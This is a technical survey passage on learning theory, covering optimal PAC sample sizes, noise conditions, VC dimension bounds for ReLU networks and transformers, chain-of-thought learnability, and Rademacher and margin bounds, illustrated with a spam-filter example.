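Noise-free labels don't guarantee the 1/ε rate either. Ben-David and Urner studied labels that the features fully determine, but by a rule that may lie outside H. The sample size then depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. They proved in 2014 that when K is infinite, as it is for age thresholds if ages are real numbers, learners still need on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² examples. If no message ever appears twice, a fixed but irregular pattern of labels is no more informative to a learner than coin tosses.

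If K is finite, the learner can memorize the labels in its sample, so only unseen inputs remain uncertain. Ben-David and colleagues reduced the sufficient sample size in this case from order K/ε to order K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on d and δ. They also constructed classes that need this many examples.

### The logarithm that ERM pays

Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, quotes an explicit form of the classical bound for rules with no errors on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of them have a risk of at most

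2·( d·log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ) ) / n

Solving for n gives a sample size of order (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. The lower bound for all learners is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, without the factor ln(1/ε).

For some classes ERM needs this factor. Suppose there are 1,010 possible messages and each rule flags exactly ten of them, so d = 10. Suppose also that the ten bad messages never arrive and D is uniform over the other 1,000. The sample then doesn't distinguish the bad messages from good ones that have not arrived yet, so ERM may flag either. After 1,000 examples, about 368 good messages are still missing, so nearly all of the ten that ERM flags are likely to be good, for a risk of almost 1%. The number of missing good messages falls to ten only after about 4,600 examples. ERM then flags about five of them, for a risk of 0.5%.

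The number 4,600 comes from 1,000 × ln(100), and the logarithm reflects how many examples it takes to see nearly every message at least once. A learner that flags only messages it has seen with the label "bad" makes no mistakes on this mail. For this class, 740 examples keep its average risk below 0.5% under every realizable distribution. But this learner is improper, because it may flag fewer than ten messages. As Høgsgaard notes, Bousquet and others proved in 2020 that for some classes no proper learner can avoid the logarithm. A learner that avoids it for every class must therefore sometimes return a rule from outside the class.

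### Removing the logarithm by voting

Simon found in 2015 that a majority vote of several ERM filters nearly removes the logarithm, because two filters trained on independent samples rarely make the same mistake. If the first filter has a risk of (d/n)·ln(n/d), the second filter's sample contains about d·ln(n/d) messages that the first one gets wrong. The second filter labels all of these correctly, so by the classical bound its error rate on such messages is only about ln ln(n/d) / ln(n/d). Both filters are therefore wrong on about (d/n)·ln ln(n/d) of all mail, which is this error rate multiplied by the first filter's risk. Votes with more filters replace the double logarithm with even slower-growing functions.

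Hanneke removed the remaining logarithmic factor in 2015 by letting the training samples overlap. His algorithm divides the sample into four parts and trains three groups of filters. Every group uses one common part, which the algorithm divides further in the same way, and leaves out a different one of the other three. If one group's vote has a risk well above d/n, the part that group left out contains many more than d messages that its vote gets wrong. Every filter in the other two groups has trained on those messages, so it rarely errs where this group's vote does. When the overall vote is wrong, at least one group's vote is wrong, and the filters in the other two groups that are also wrong make up at least a sixth of all the filters. These joint errors are rare enough to give the overall vote a risk of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

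Hanneke's algorithm trains about n^0.79 filters, or roughly 1,500 for 10,000 examples. Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging, a standard method from 1996, achieves the same rate with far fewer. Bagging draws random subsamples with replacement, trains a filter on each and takes a majority vote. Larsen's theorem requires 18·ln(2n/δ) subsamples, about 233 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and each may be as small as 2% of the original sample.

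An older approach, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1988, uses the one-inclusion graph instead of ERM. The graph has a node for each labelling that H produces on n + 1 messages, and an edge between any two labellings that differ on exactly one message. When one label is hidden, the other labels leave either one possible labelling or two joined by an edge. If two remain, the algorithm chooses the one the edge points to, having assigned each edge a direction in advance.

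For age thresholds, the graph is a single path from the labelling that flags nothing to the one that flags everything. If every link points towards more flags, the algorithm flags a message whenever its label is uncertain, so its only mistake is on the youngest message that the correct rule passes. For any class of VC dimension d, the links can be directed so that hiding each of the n + 1 labels in turn leads to at most d mistakes. The new message is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the average risk is at most d/(n + 1).

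With d = 10, 999 examples are therefore enough for an average risk of 1%. Using Markov's inequality to guarantee a risk below 1% with 99% confidence takes about 100,000 examples. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the algorithm also always achieves the optimal rate with high confidence. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) refuted this by constructing cases where the bound from Markov's inequality is essentially the best possible.

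Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, solved the problem with another vote. They run the one-inclusion algorithm on the first n/4 examples, then on the first n/4 + 1, and so on up to n − 1, and take a majority vote over these predictors. Starting at n/4 avoids a logarithm. A predictor trained on t examples has an average risk of about d/t, and adding these risks up from t = 1 would give about d·ln n, while starting at n/4 gives about d·ln 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the vote is at most

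9.64·( d + ln(2/δ) ) / n

### A majority vote of three

The simplest vote splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains one ERM filter on each and follows the majority. In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved that its average risk has the optimal order d/n, but their high-confidence bound still contained a double logarithm. They also studied a version by Simon that trains the filters on the first third, the first two thirds and the whole of the sample, so two filters have more data but the three are no longer independent. For some classes, the risk of this version does contain the double logarithm.

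In June 2026 Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the optimal high-confidence bound for three separate blocks. Rawal had first found a longer proof, and the two researchers used GPT-5.5 Pro to help simplify it. Its main steps are these, with m = n/3 examples in each block:

1. *Overlaps.* The vote is wrong only where at least two filters are wrong. Its risk is therefore at most the sum, over the three pairs of filters, of the probability that both filters in the pair are wrong.

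2. *Squares.* Let α(x) be the probability, over the draw of a block, that the resulting filter mislabels message x. Two filters come from independent blocks, so both mislabel x with probability α(x)². The average overlap is the average of α² over all mail.

3. *Few messages are hard.* Let G be the set of messages with α(x) > a. If G made up a large share of mail, a block would contain many messages from G. The filter labels all of these correctly, so the classical ERM bound would make its error rate within G smaller than a. But its average error rate there is above a by definition. It follows that G has probability at most of order d·ln(e/a)/(am).

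4. *Adding up.* The average of α² is the integral of 2a·P(α > a) over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound on G, and the integral of ln(e/a) is just 2, so the average overlap is of order d/m. For a single filter, the average of α is the integral of P(α > a). With no factor a to cancel the 1/a, a logarithm remains.

5. *High confidence.* The argument extends to q new messages, added one at a time, where each step assumes that the filter was wrong on all the earlier ones. It shows that the q-th power of the overlap is on average at most (62,400·(d + q)/m)^q. Taking q to be ln(1/δ), rounded up, and applying Markov's inequality to the q-th power of the vote's risk completes the proof.

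With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most 10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/n. Any deterministic ERM algorithm can produce the three filters, as long as the same one is used for each block.

### The agnostic setting and the best achievable error

ERM is already optimal in the agnostic worst case. A technique called chaining removes the logarithm from its uniform-convergence bound. This gives a sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², which matches the lower bound.

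That lower bound comes from the biased coins, where the lowest risk in H, L*, is close to one half. Whenever two yes-or-no filters disagree, one of them is wrong, so h and h* can disagree on at most 2L* + ε of all mail. Substituting this bound for p in p/ε² gives a sample size of order L*/ε² + 1/ε, multiplied as before by d + ln(1/δ). When L* is small, the agnostic sample size is therefore close to the realizable one.

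In August 2026 Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner that achieves this rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, its excess risk is at most a constant times

√( L*·(d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n

They also derive a matching lower bound from earlier work by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. For every learner, some class of VC dimension d and some distribution with the given L* lead to an excess risk of at least a smaller constant times the same expression, with probability at least δ. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) proves a counterpart for more than two labels.

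Suppose L* = 0.05, d = 100, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, so that d + ln(1/δ) is 104.6. The square-root term is 0.0072 and the other term is 0.0010. Ignoring the constant, the excess risk is about 0.8 percentage points, for a total risk of 5.8%. The worst-case formula, which leaves out L*, would give an excess of 3.2 points.

ERM's bound multiplies d by ln(1/L*) inside the square root and by ln(n/d) in the other term. With constants again ignored, this makes the excess 1.9 points. When L* is near one half, ln(1/L*) is close to a constant and the term containing ln(n/d) is negligible, so ERM can be optimal in the worst case without being optimal for small L*.

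The new learner extends the one-inclusion graph to all 2ⁿ labellings of the sample, because the correct labels may not match any rule in H. It has to direct every link so that the number of mistakes stays close to the number made by the best rule. To find suitable directions, the proof hides a random half of the labels and picks the rule that best fits the other half. Suppose two labellings differ only on one message and the label of that message is hidden. Both labellings then lead to the same rule, which is wrong on that message for exactly one of them. Averaging over the random halves gives each link a preferred direction in the form of weights, and a theorem of Hall turns the weights into definite directions. If the best rule makes k mistakes on the sample, the resulting predictor makes at most

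k + 120·√(dk) + 7,202·d

mistakes when each label is hidden in turn.

Mathiasen and colleagues then average predictors trained on longer and longer parts of the sample, as in the realizable one-inclusion vote. A plain majority vote could have twice the average risk of the predictors it combines. The doubling does not matter when L* = 0, but with L* = 5% the risk could be about 10% however large n was. The learner avoids this by using a third of the sample to choose the share of votes needed to flag a message.

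The learner uses neither L* nor δ, but engineers planning a sample size with this bound need an upper limit on L*, perhaps from the test error of last year's filter if that filter belongs to H. The proved constant is too large for the formula to be used directly. It is 2 × 10⁸, with ln(48/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), so in the example the bound on the risk stays above 100% until n reaches about 2.4 × 10¹⁷.

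### Noise conditions between the two settings

In other intermediate settings, the labels are noisy but H contains the best possible rule, the Bayes classifier, which gives each message its more likely label. Under the Massart condition, each message's actual label differs from its Bayes label with probability at most η, where η is below one half.

If η is 10%, the Bayes classifier is wrong at most 10% of the time on any given message, and a filter that disagrees with it is wrong at least 90% of the time. Each disagreement therefore adds at least 0.8 to the excess risk, and in general at least 1 − 2η. An excess risk of ε is then possible only if p is at most ε/(1 − 2η). For finite classes, *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) uses this argument to derive a sample size of order

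ln(N/δ) / ( ε(1 − 2η) )

With 10% noise, this is only 25% more than in the realizable setting, apart from constants. If the noise is exactly 10% everywhere, L* is also 10%, and the bound in L* requires about nine times as many examples at ε = 0.01 because it also covers errors that are not random. The benefit disappears as η approaches one half. At η = 49.5%, 1 − 2η is 0.01, so for ε = 0.01 the sample size is again of order 1/ε².

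The Massart condition excludes messages that are almost as likely to be bad as fine. These often score near a filter's threshold, where a small change in the features changes the more likely label. The Tsybakov condition allows such messages if they are rare. For some α between 0 and 1, the share of mail whose probability of being bad is within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). With α = 1/2 the exponent is 1, so halving t halves the permitted share.

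Under this condition, p is at most of order ε^α, so p/ε² is at most of order 1/ε^(2−α). Massart and Nédélec (2006) proved an ERM bound with this rate and an extra logarithm. In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) removed the logarithm and proved that the optimal sample size is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε^(2−α). Their learner divides the inputs into regions with roughly similar noise levels and looks for a rule in H that meets a separate error limit in each region. It is a proper learner, although proper learners can't always be optimal in the realizable setting. The constant depends on the noise parameters, and the guarantee applies only once n is large enough.

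| Assumption | Dependence on ε | Value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Some rule in H is perfect | 1/ε | 100 |
| Massart noise, η = 10% | 1/(ε(1 − 2η)) | 125 |
| Best rule in H has risk L* = 5% | L*/ε² + 1/ε | 600 |
| Tsybakov noise, α = 1/2 | 1/ε^1.5 | 1,000 |
| None | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

These values leave out constants and the factor for the size of the class. They also depend on assumptions that may be hard to check. If noise comes from careless labelling, the engineers can estimate η by having several people label the same messages. That estimate does not establish whether the Bayes classifier belongs to H, which both noise conditions require.

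### "Optimal up to constants" is not a sample size

An optimal rate describes how the sample size grows with d, 1/ε and ln(1/δ), but engineers also need the constant factor. The table gives the sample sizes from guarantees proved for the realizable case, with d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01.

| Learner | Examples |
|---|---|
| Any learner: at least | 456 |
| One-inclusion vote: enough | 14,700 |
| ERM, sharper classical bound: enough | 29,500 |
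| ERM, looser classical bound: enough | 59,500 |
| Majority of three: enough | 14,600,000,000 |

The figure of 456 is (1 − ε)·ln(1/δ)/ε, a bound by Blumer and colleagues that Hanneke quotes. It does not depend on d, and the bound that does, (d − 1)/(32ε), gives only 28 here. The two ERM figures come from classical theorems for rules that make no training errors, in the explicit forms that Høgsgaard and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy use. Bagging is missing from the table because Larsen's theorem leaves its constant unspecified.

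The enormous figure for the majority of three comes from the proof, and there is no reason to think the method itself needs that much data. Rounding accounts for part of it, since the constants inside the proof would give about 2.3 billion. Even so, the optimal bound of 10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/n is smaller than ERM's bound, which includes a logarithm, only if n/d is a number with about 1.5 million digits.

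The one-inclusion vote has a much better constant, but its bound is not always the smallest either. For a class with d = 1, such as the age thresholds, the bound requires about 6,100 examples at the same ε and δ, while the sharper ERM bound requires about 4,400. Counting the rules in a finite class can also give a smaller number. A class with d = 10 has at least 1,024 rules, and if it has exactly that many, 1,154 examples are enough for ERM by the finite-class formula.

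For an arbitrary class with d = 10, these theorems put the worst-case sample size of the best learner between 456 and 14,700. The upper figure applies only to the one-inclusion vote, so engineers who train a single filter by ERM should plan for 29,500 examples, provided they have reason to believe that a perfect filter exists.

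## VC dimension of neural networks and transformers

The sample sizes above depend on the VC dimension d. For a neural network, d is hard to calculate because each weight affects the output through all the later layers.

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The most common activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A network used as a mail filter flags a message if its last unit's output is positive. Engineers choose the arrangement of units before training, so the hypothesis class contains one rule for each setting of the weights. Below, W is the number of weights including biases, L the number of layers and U the number of units.

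### Pseudo-dimension

Some networks predict a number, such as how many complaints a message will cause, but the VC dimension applies only to yes-or-no rules. The pseudo-dimension extends it to numerical predictions by comparing each prediction f(x) with a threshold y chosen for the input x. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which, with some fixed choice of thresholds, the class produces every pattern of yes-or-no answers to whether f(x) > y. Setting every threshold to 0 gives the VC dimension of the filters that flag x when f(x) > 0, so the pseudo-dimension is at least as large.

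*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) states that the VC dimension and pseudo-dimension are equal for any fixed architecture. This is false for a network with one input, one ReLU unit and a linear output. Its output is monotone in the input x, so it can't classify the outer two of three points as positive and the middle one as negative, and its VC dimension is 2. But with thresholds 0, 1 and 2 at the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the network can produce all eight patterns of outputs above and below the thresholds. For example, 0.5 + 3·ReLU(x − 1) takes the values 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, which are above, below and above their thresholds. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at least 3.

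The upper bounds below still apply to both dimensions, because a network can test whether f(x) > y by taking y as an extra input and subtracting it from f(x) at the end, which adds no adjustable weights.

### Counting the labellings of a ReLU network

To bound the growth function, we hold m inputs fixed and treat the weights as variables. For example, at the input x = 1, the network w₃·ReLU(w₁x) + w₄·ReLU(w₂x) outputs w₃w₁ + w₄w₂ if w₁ and w₂ are both positive, and w₃w₁ if only w₁ is positive. The signs of w₁ and w₂ divide the possible weights into four regions, and in each region the output is a polynomial in the weights.

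Warren's theorem of 1968 limits how many sign patterns polynomials can produce. For k polynomials of degree at most r in W variables, with k at least W, the number of patterns is at most

2·(2ekr/W)^W

For fixed W and r, this grows only as a power of k, although 2ᵏ patterns of plus and minus are conceivable. Bartlett and colleagues apply the theorem one layer at a time:

1. For each of the m inputs, the total at each first-layer unit is a linear function of the weights. The signs of these totals show which units are on. Warren's theorem limits the number of sign patterns, and we divide the weight space into one region for each pattern.
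2. Within a region, each first-layer unit outputs either its total or 0, whichever the pattern dictates. The totals in the second layer are therefore polynomials of degree at most 2, and their signs divide the region further.
3. Each later layer raises the degree by at most 1 and divides the regions again.
4. In each final region, the output for each input is a single polynomial of degree at most L. Warren's theorem now limits the number of labellings in that region.

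Multiplying these limits gives

Π(m) ≤ the product over layers i = 1, …, L of 2·(2e·m·i·kᵢ / Wᵢ)^Wᵢ

where kᵢ is the number of units in layer i and Wᵢ the number of weights in layers 1 to i. If the network shatters the m inputs, the left side is 2ᵐ. The logarithm of the right side grows only like ln m, so m can't exceed a value of order WL·log W.

The factor L appears because each weight is a variable in the polynomials of its own layer and every later layer, and the bound counts it once for each of those layers. If the units are thresholds that output 0 or 1, their outputs are constant within a region, so each weight counts only in its own layer and the factor L disappears.

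Depth can increase a network's VC dimension. Bartlett and colleagues construct ReLU networks with VC dimension of order WL·log(W/L) by storing many labels in the binary digits of one weight, much as the sine family does with θ. The sine function can read out any digit in one step, but a ReLU network has to extract the digits in blocks. Each block takes five layers and yields about ½·log₂(W/L) digits, so deeper networks can use more of the labels stored in each weight.

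### How the activation changes the bound

Suppose the mail filter has 100 features, two hidden layers of 50 units each and one output unit. Then W is 5,050 + 2,550 + 51 = 7,651, L is 3 and U is 101. The last column of the table gives upper bounds on d for this filter. The first three come from the largest m that satisfies the inequality above, or its counterpart for the other activation.

| Activation | VC dimension for real-valued weights | Upper bound for the filter |
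|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Order W·log W | 97,000 |
| ReLU | Between order WL·log(W/L) and WL·log W | 245,000 |
| Piecewise polynomial, such as squared ReLU | At most order WL² + WL·log W | 264,000 |
| Sigmoid | At most order W²U² | 600 billion, ignoring constants |

The lower bound for ReLU networks concerns specially built architectures, so it doesn't show how close 245,000 is to the true value for this filter.

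The sigmoid activation, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is a smooth version of the threshold. With sigmoids, the weight space can't be divided into regions where the output is a polynomial, so Warren's theorem doesn't apply. In 1997 Karpinski and Macintyre instead used a theorem of Khovanskii that covers equations containing exponentials. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang et al., 2026) explains that the logarithm of Khovanskii's bound grows with the square of the number of exponentials. The argument considers up to W equations at once, each with about U exponentials, which leads to a bound on the VC dimension of order W²U².

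This bound may be far too high. For two-layer sigmoid networks, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) lists a lower bound of only W·log W, and a nearly linear upper bound if the inputs are integers in a limited range. The 1997 bound was still in use for general sigmoid networks in November 2026, when *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reported that it implies a network that looks up one of n input bits needs at least on the order of n^(1/4) units. The best known construction uses about √n.

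For most other common activations, d is at least finite. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (2026) shows that sample complexity is finite for networks built from functions that, roughly speaking, can't oscillate forever. These include ReLUs and sigmoids but not sine on the whole real line.

All these bounds allow weights with unlimited precision. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the filter has at most 2^(32W) versions, so d is at most 32 × 7,651 = 244,832, whatever the activation. This is almost the same as the bound from Warren's theorem for the ReLU filter, but over two million times smaller than the bound for sigmoids.

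### A sample size for the ReLU filter

With d = 245,000 and ε = 0.01, the optimal realizable rate d/ε gives about 25 million examples, ignoring the constant factor, the small term for δ and the logarithm that ERM may add. The sharper classical bound for ERM includes all three and requires about 680 million examples at δ = 0.05.

For 32-bit weights, the finite-class formula gives a much tighter bound. ln N is at most 244,832 × ln 2, or about 170,000, so 17 million examples are enough, with no constants ignored. Both guarantees assume that some setting of the weights is perfect and that training finds a setting that makes no errors on the sample. If no setting is perfect, d/ε² gives about 2.5 billion examples, ignoring constants.

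### Transformers with hard attention

A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, reads a sequence of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each position. Its attention layers move information between positions. For each position, an attention head scores that position and all earlier ones, then averages their contents using weights based on the scores. Softmax attention makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the score. Hard attention puts all the weight on the position with the highest score, or splits it equally among tied positions.

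Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, proved that a hard-attention transformer with ReLU units has a VC dimension of at most order

LW·log(TW)

These bounds allow arbitrary real weights, whereas earlier ones limited the weights' size, an approach the next section covers. They leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers use.

The proof extends the region count for ReLU networks. Within a region, each attention score is a polynomial in the weights, and so is the difference between any two scores. The signs of these differences determine which position has the highest score and whether there are ties. Once the signs are fixed, attention is an average with constant coefficients, so its output is again a polynomial in the weights and the count can continue to the ReLU units.

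For each position, the proof compares every pair of positions up to that point, which makes about T³/6 comparisons per head and input, or 167 million at T = 1,000. But the proof uses the logarithm of Warren's bound, and the logarithm of T³ is 3·log T, so doubling the length of the text adds only a fixed multiple of LW to the VC dimension bound.

Yang and colleagues also construct transformers with a VC dimension of order LW·log(TW/L). In the attention part of the construction, the input text lists every possible labelling of about log₂ T examples, one at each position. The attention head reads the position given by a stored address, so a single lookup supplies log₂ T labels. Each weight can hold one address per layer. With six layers and T = 1,000, each weight would need about 66 bits, so the construction would not fit in 32-bit weights.

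### Why softmax is different

The proof for hard attention fails for softmax attention because softmax contains exponentials. Softmax can also simulate a sigmoid, so any general bound for softmax attention must deal with the same difficulties as a bound for sigmoid networks.

For softmax transformers with a fixed architecture, Dooley and colleagues proved an upper bound on the VC dimension of order T⁴, where T is the input length. Each head computes about T² exponentials, one for every pair of positions, and the bound from Khovanskii's theorem grows with the square of that number. They also proved a lower bound of order T by varying only the numbers that encode positions. Doubling the input length multiplies the upper bound by 16, but nobody has shown that the VC dimension itself grows that fast.

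### A sample size for a transformer

Suppose a hard-attention transformer with W = 1 million weights and L = 6 layers classifies texts of T = 1,000 tokens. With logarithms to base 2, LW·log(TW) is 6 million × 29.9, or about 179 million. Dividing by ε = 0.01 gives about 18 billion labelled texts. This figure omits the constant in the bound on d and the constant and logarithm in the sample-size formula, so it shows how the requirement grows but is not suitable for planning.

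For 32-bit weights, the finite-class formula gives a sample size of 2.2 billion texts, including all constants. This figure applies to both softmax and hard attention, and to texts of any fixed length. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, many networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on natural data, so networks can succeed with fewer examples than such formulas give.

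### Learning from written-out steps

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Joshi and colleagues introduced a PAC model of this process in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025). A rule from a class H maps the text so far to the next token. The same rule runs s times, with each output added to the text before the next run, and the last token is the answer. Training examples may include all the steps or only the answer. The results below assume that some rule in H produces every training example exactly.

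If the examples show only answers, the sample size can grow in proportion to s. In one construction by Joshi and colleagues, inputs belong to d groups, and each group has s − 1 unknown bits, one for each of its inputs. The correct rule writes out all the bits of the input's group, then answers with the bit for that input. With d = 10 and s = 101, there are 1,000 unknown bits. An example that shows only the answer reveals one of them, while an example with all the steps reveals all 100 bits of the input's group.

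In the worst case, the sample size grows in proportion to s. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) showed in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that when the examples contain only answers, essentially any rate of growth between constant and linear occurs for some class. They also proved that the sample size need not depend on s if the examples show all the steps.

A training example with 1,000 steps tests a rule 1,000 times, which makes this result less surprising. A single wrong token can still spoil the whole chain, and if a rule made independent mistakes in 0.1% of its steps, 63% of its 1,000-step chains would contain at least one.

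The bound of Hanneke and colleagues contains an extra factor that can be exponential in d. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removes it. When tokens are 0 or 1 and d is the VC dimension of H, learning to reproduce whole chains takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, the same as learning a single token. For larger vocabularies, a different dimension replaces the VC dimension. Li's learner is impractical because it must rebuild a one-inclusion graph for every new prompt.

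Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) achieved the same rate in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*. In their version of bagging, each rule must reproduce every chain in its subsample, and the rules vote on one token at a time. Sixteen rules are enough when s = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, and doubling s adds only one more.

Their proof picks, for each possible example, the step where a rule trained on a random sample is most likely to fail. This choice doesn't depend on the particular training sample. Every trained rule gets that step right on its own training examples, so the problem reduces to predicting one token per example. On most new examples, a large majority of the rules is therefore right at each step, even if different rules fail at different steps. A single rule has to be right at every step, and for some classes this requires an extra factor of log s.

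For hard-attention transformers, Yang and colleagues found that teacher forcing, which trains the transformer to reproduce every step, is nearly optimal in the worst case. It takes on the order of LW·log((T + s)W)/ε examples, apart from a factor of ln(1/ε) and the term for δ. The bound depends on the length s because the transformer takes its own earlier steps as input, which lengthens the text from T to T + s tokens. For the transformer with a million weights, adding 9,000 written-out steps to a 1,000-token prompt raises LW·log(TW) from 179 million to 199 million, an increase of 11%.

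## Bounds that use the data: Rademacher complexity, covering numbers and margins

The VC dimension ignores three things that could make learning easier. The actual mail may be much simpler than the worst distribution, the filter's weights may be small, and the filter may place most messages far from its decision threshold. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) point out a further problem for neural networks: if a class can fit every labelling of the sample, counting labellings alone can't distinguish it from the class of all functions.

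### Fitting random signs

From here on, bad messages have the label +1 and fine ones −1. Suppose the engineers replace the labels of their n messages with coin flips σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1. No filter can predict such labels on new mail, so any success on the sample shows only how flexible the class is. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F measures this success:

Rad(F) = average over the coin flips of the largest value, over f in F, of (1/n)·Σ σᵢf(xᵢ)

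For filters that output +1 or −1, the sum divided by n is the share of coins the filter matches minus the share it misses. If the best filter matches 53% of the coins on average, Rad is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06. Rad is 0 for a class with a single fixed filter and 1 for a class that shatters the sample.

Rademacher complexity depends on the sampled messages. A linear mail filter with 1,000 features has a VC dimension of 1,001. If 990 of those features are 0 in every sampled message, their weights have no effect on the filter's output for the sample, and its Rademacher complexity is the same as for a linear filter that uses only the other ten features.

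The engineers can estimate Rad by training on one set of coin flips. With n = 100,000, the probability that the result falls more than 0.008 below the average is at most 5%. But if training doesn't find the filter that best fits the coin flips, the estimate is too low and the resulting guarantee may be false.

### From random signs to a guarantee

For any loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

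R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2·Rad(losses of F) + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The proof starts from the ghost sample used in the fundamental theorem, but needs no count of labellings:

1. Let G be the largest value of R(f) − Rₙ(f) over the class. As before, McDiarmid's inequality shows that G exceeds its average by more than √(ln(2/δ)/2n) with probability at most δ/2.
2. Replace R(f) with the empirical risk on a ghost sample, which can't lower the average of G, and swap pairs at random as before. Each pair's contribution to the gap is then multiplied by a coin flip σᵢ.
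3. The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values of its parts. Splitting the gap into its ghost and training parts gives twice the average Rademacher complexity.
4. Changing one example moves Rad by at most 1/n. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces its average over samples with its value on the actual sample, which adds the remaining 2·√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

The 0–1 loss equals (1 − y·h(x))/2, so the complexity of the losses is half that of the filters, which cancels the factor 2 in the bound. With n = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and Rad = 0.06, every filter's risk is at most 0.073 above its empirical risk.

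### Rules for calculating the complexity

Massart's lemma covers finite sets. If the class produces only N different vectors of outputs on the sample, each with a root-mean-square size of at most r, then

Rad ≤ r·√( 2 ln N / n )

The proof bounds the exponential of λ times the largest sum Σσᵢvᵢ by the total of the corresponding exponentials over all N vectors. Each vector's exponential averages at most exp(λ²nr²/2) over the random signs σᵢ. The average largest sum is therefore at most (ln N)/λ + λnr²/2, and minimizing this bound over λ gives the lemma.

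When the outputs are +1 and −1, r = 1 and N is at most the growth function Π(n). For d = 3 and n = 10,000, this gives a margin of error of 0.085 with 95% confidence, compared with the 0.129 derived earlier for the same class.

Passing every output through a function whose slope never exceeds L in absolute value multiplies Rad by at most L (the contraction rule). Adding all weighted averages of a class's rules to the class doesn't change Rad, because an average never exceeds the largest of its terms.

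For linear scores w·x, suppose the weight vector w has length at most B and each message, as a vector, has length at most r. For given coin flips, the best w points in the direction of Σσᵢxᵢ, so the largest value is B/n times the length of that sum. The cross terms in its squared length average to 0, which leaves at most nr². Therefore

Rad ≤ B·r / √n

The number of features does not appear.

### The margin bound for linear classifiers

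A linear filter flags a message when w·x is positive. Its margin on an example is y·(w·x), which is positive when the filter classifies the example correctly. If w has length 1, the size of the margin is the distance from the message to the decision boundary.

The 0–1 loss jumps at the boundary, so the contraction rule can't handle it. The proof uses a ramp instead, a loss that is 1 for margins up to 0, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at a margin of γ. Its slope is 1/γ. The ramp is never below the 0–1 loss, and never above 1 for examples with margins below γ or above 0 for the rest. For B = r = 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

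R(w) ≤ (share of the sample with margin below γ) + 2/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The last term is smaller than in the general bound because the bound on Rad holds for every sample, so the proof doesn't need its last step.

With γ = 0.1, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is 2/(0.1 × 316), or 0.063, and the last term is 0.004. If every training message has a margin of at least 0.1, the risk is at most 6.7%. The table compares this bound with the sharper classical ERM bound for filters that make no training errors.

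| Features | Bound from VC dimension | Bound from margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | Over 100% | 6.7% |

Below about 300 features, the margin bound is the weaker of the two.

### Fat-shattering dimension

For real-valued scores, the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ plays the role of the VC dimension. It is the largest number of inputs for which some fixed thresholds, one per input, let the class place its outputs at least γ/2 above or below them in every pattern. The pseudo-dimension requires no such gap, so it also counts differences in output that are too small to matter.

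Suppose linear scores with B = r = 1 fat-shatter k inputs. For every set of coin flips, some linear score is then at least γ/2 from each input's threshold, on the side that input's coin indicates. The thresholds' contribution averages to zero over the coin flips, so Rad is at least γ/2. But Rad is at most 1/√k, so k ≤ 4/γ². Margins of 0.1 on both sides correspond to γ = 0.2 and k ≤ 100. A set of 100 inputs reaches this limit if each input lies at distance 1 along its own axis and each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. The weight vector then has length 1 for every choice of signs.

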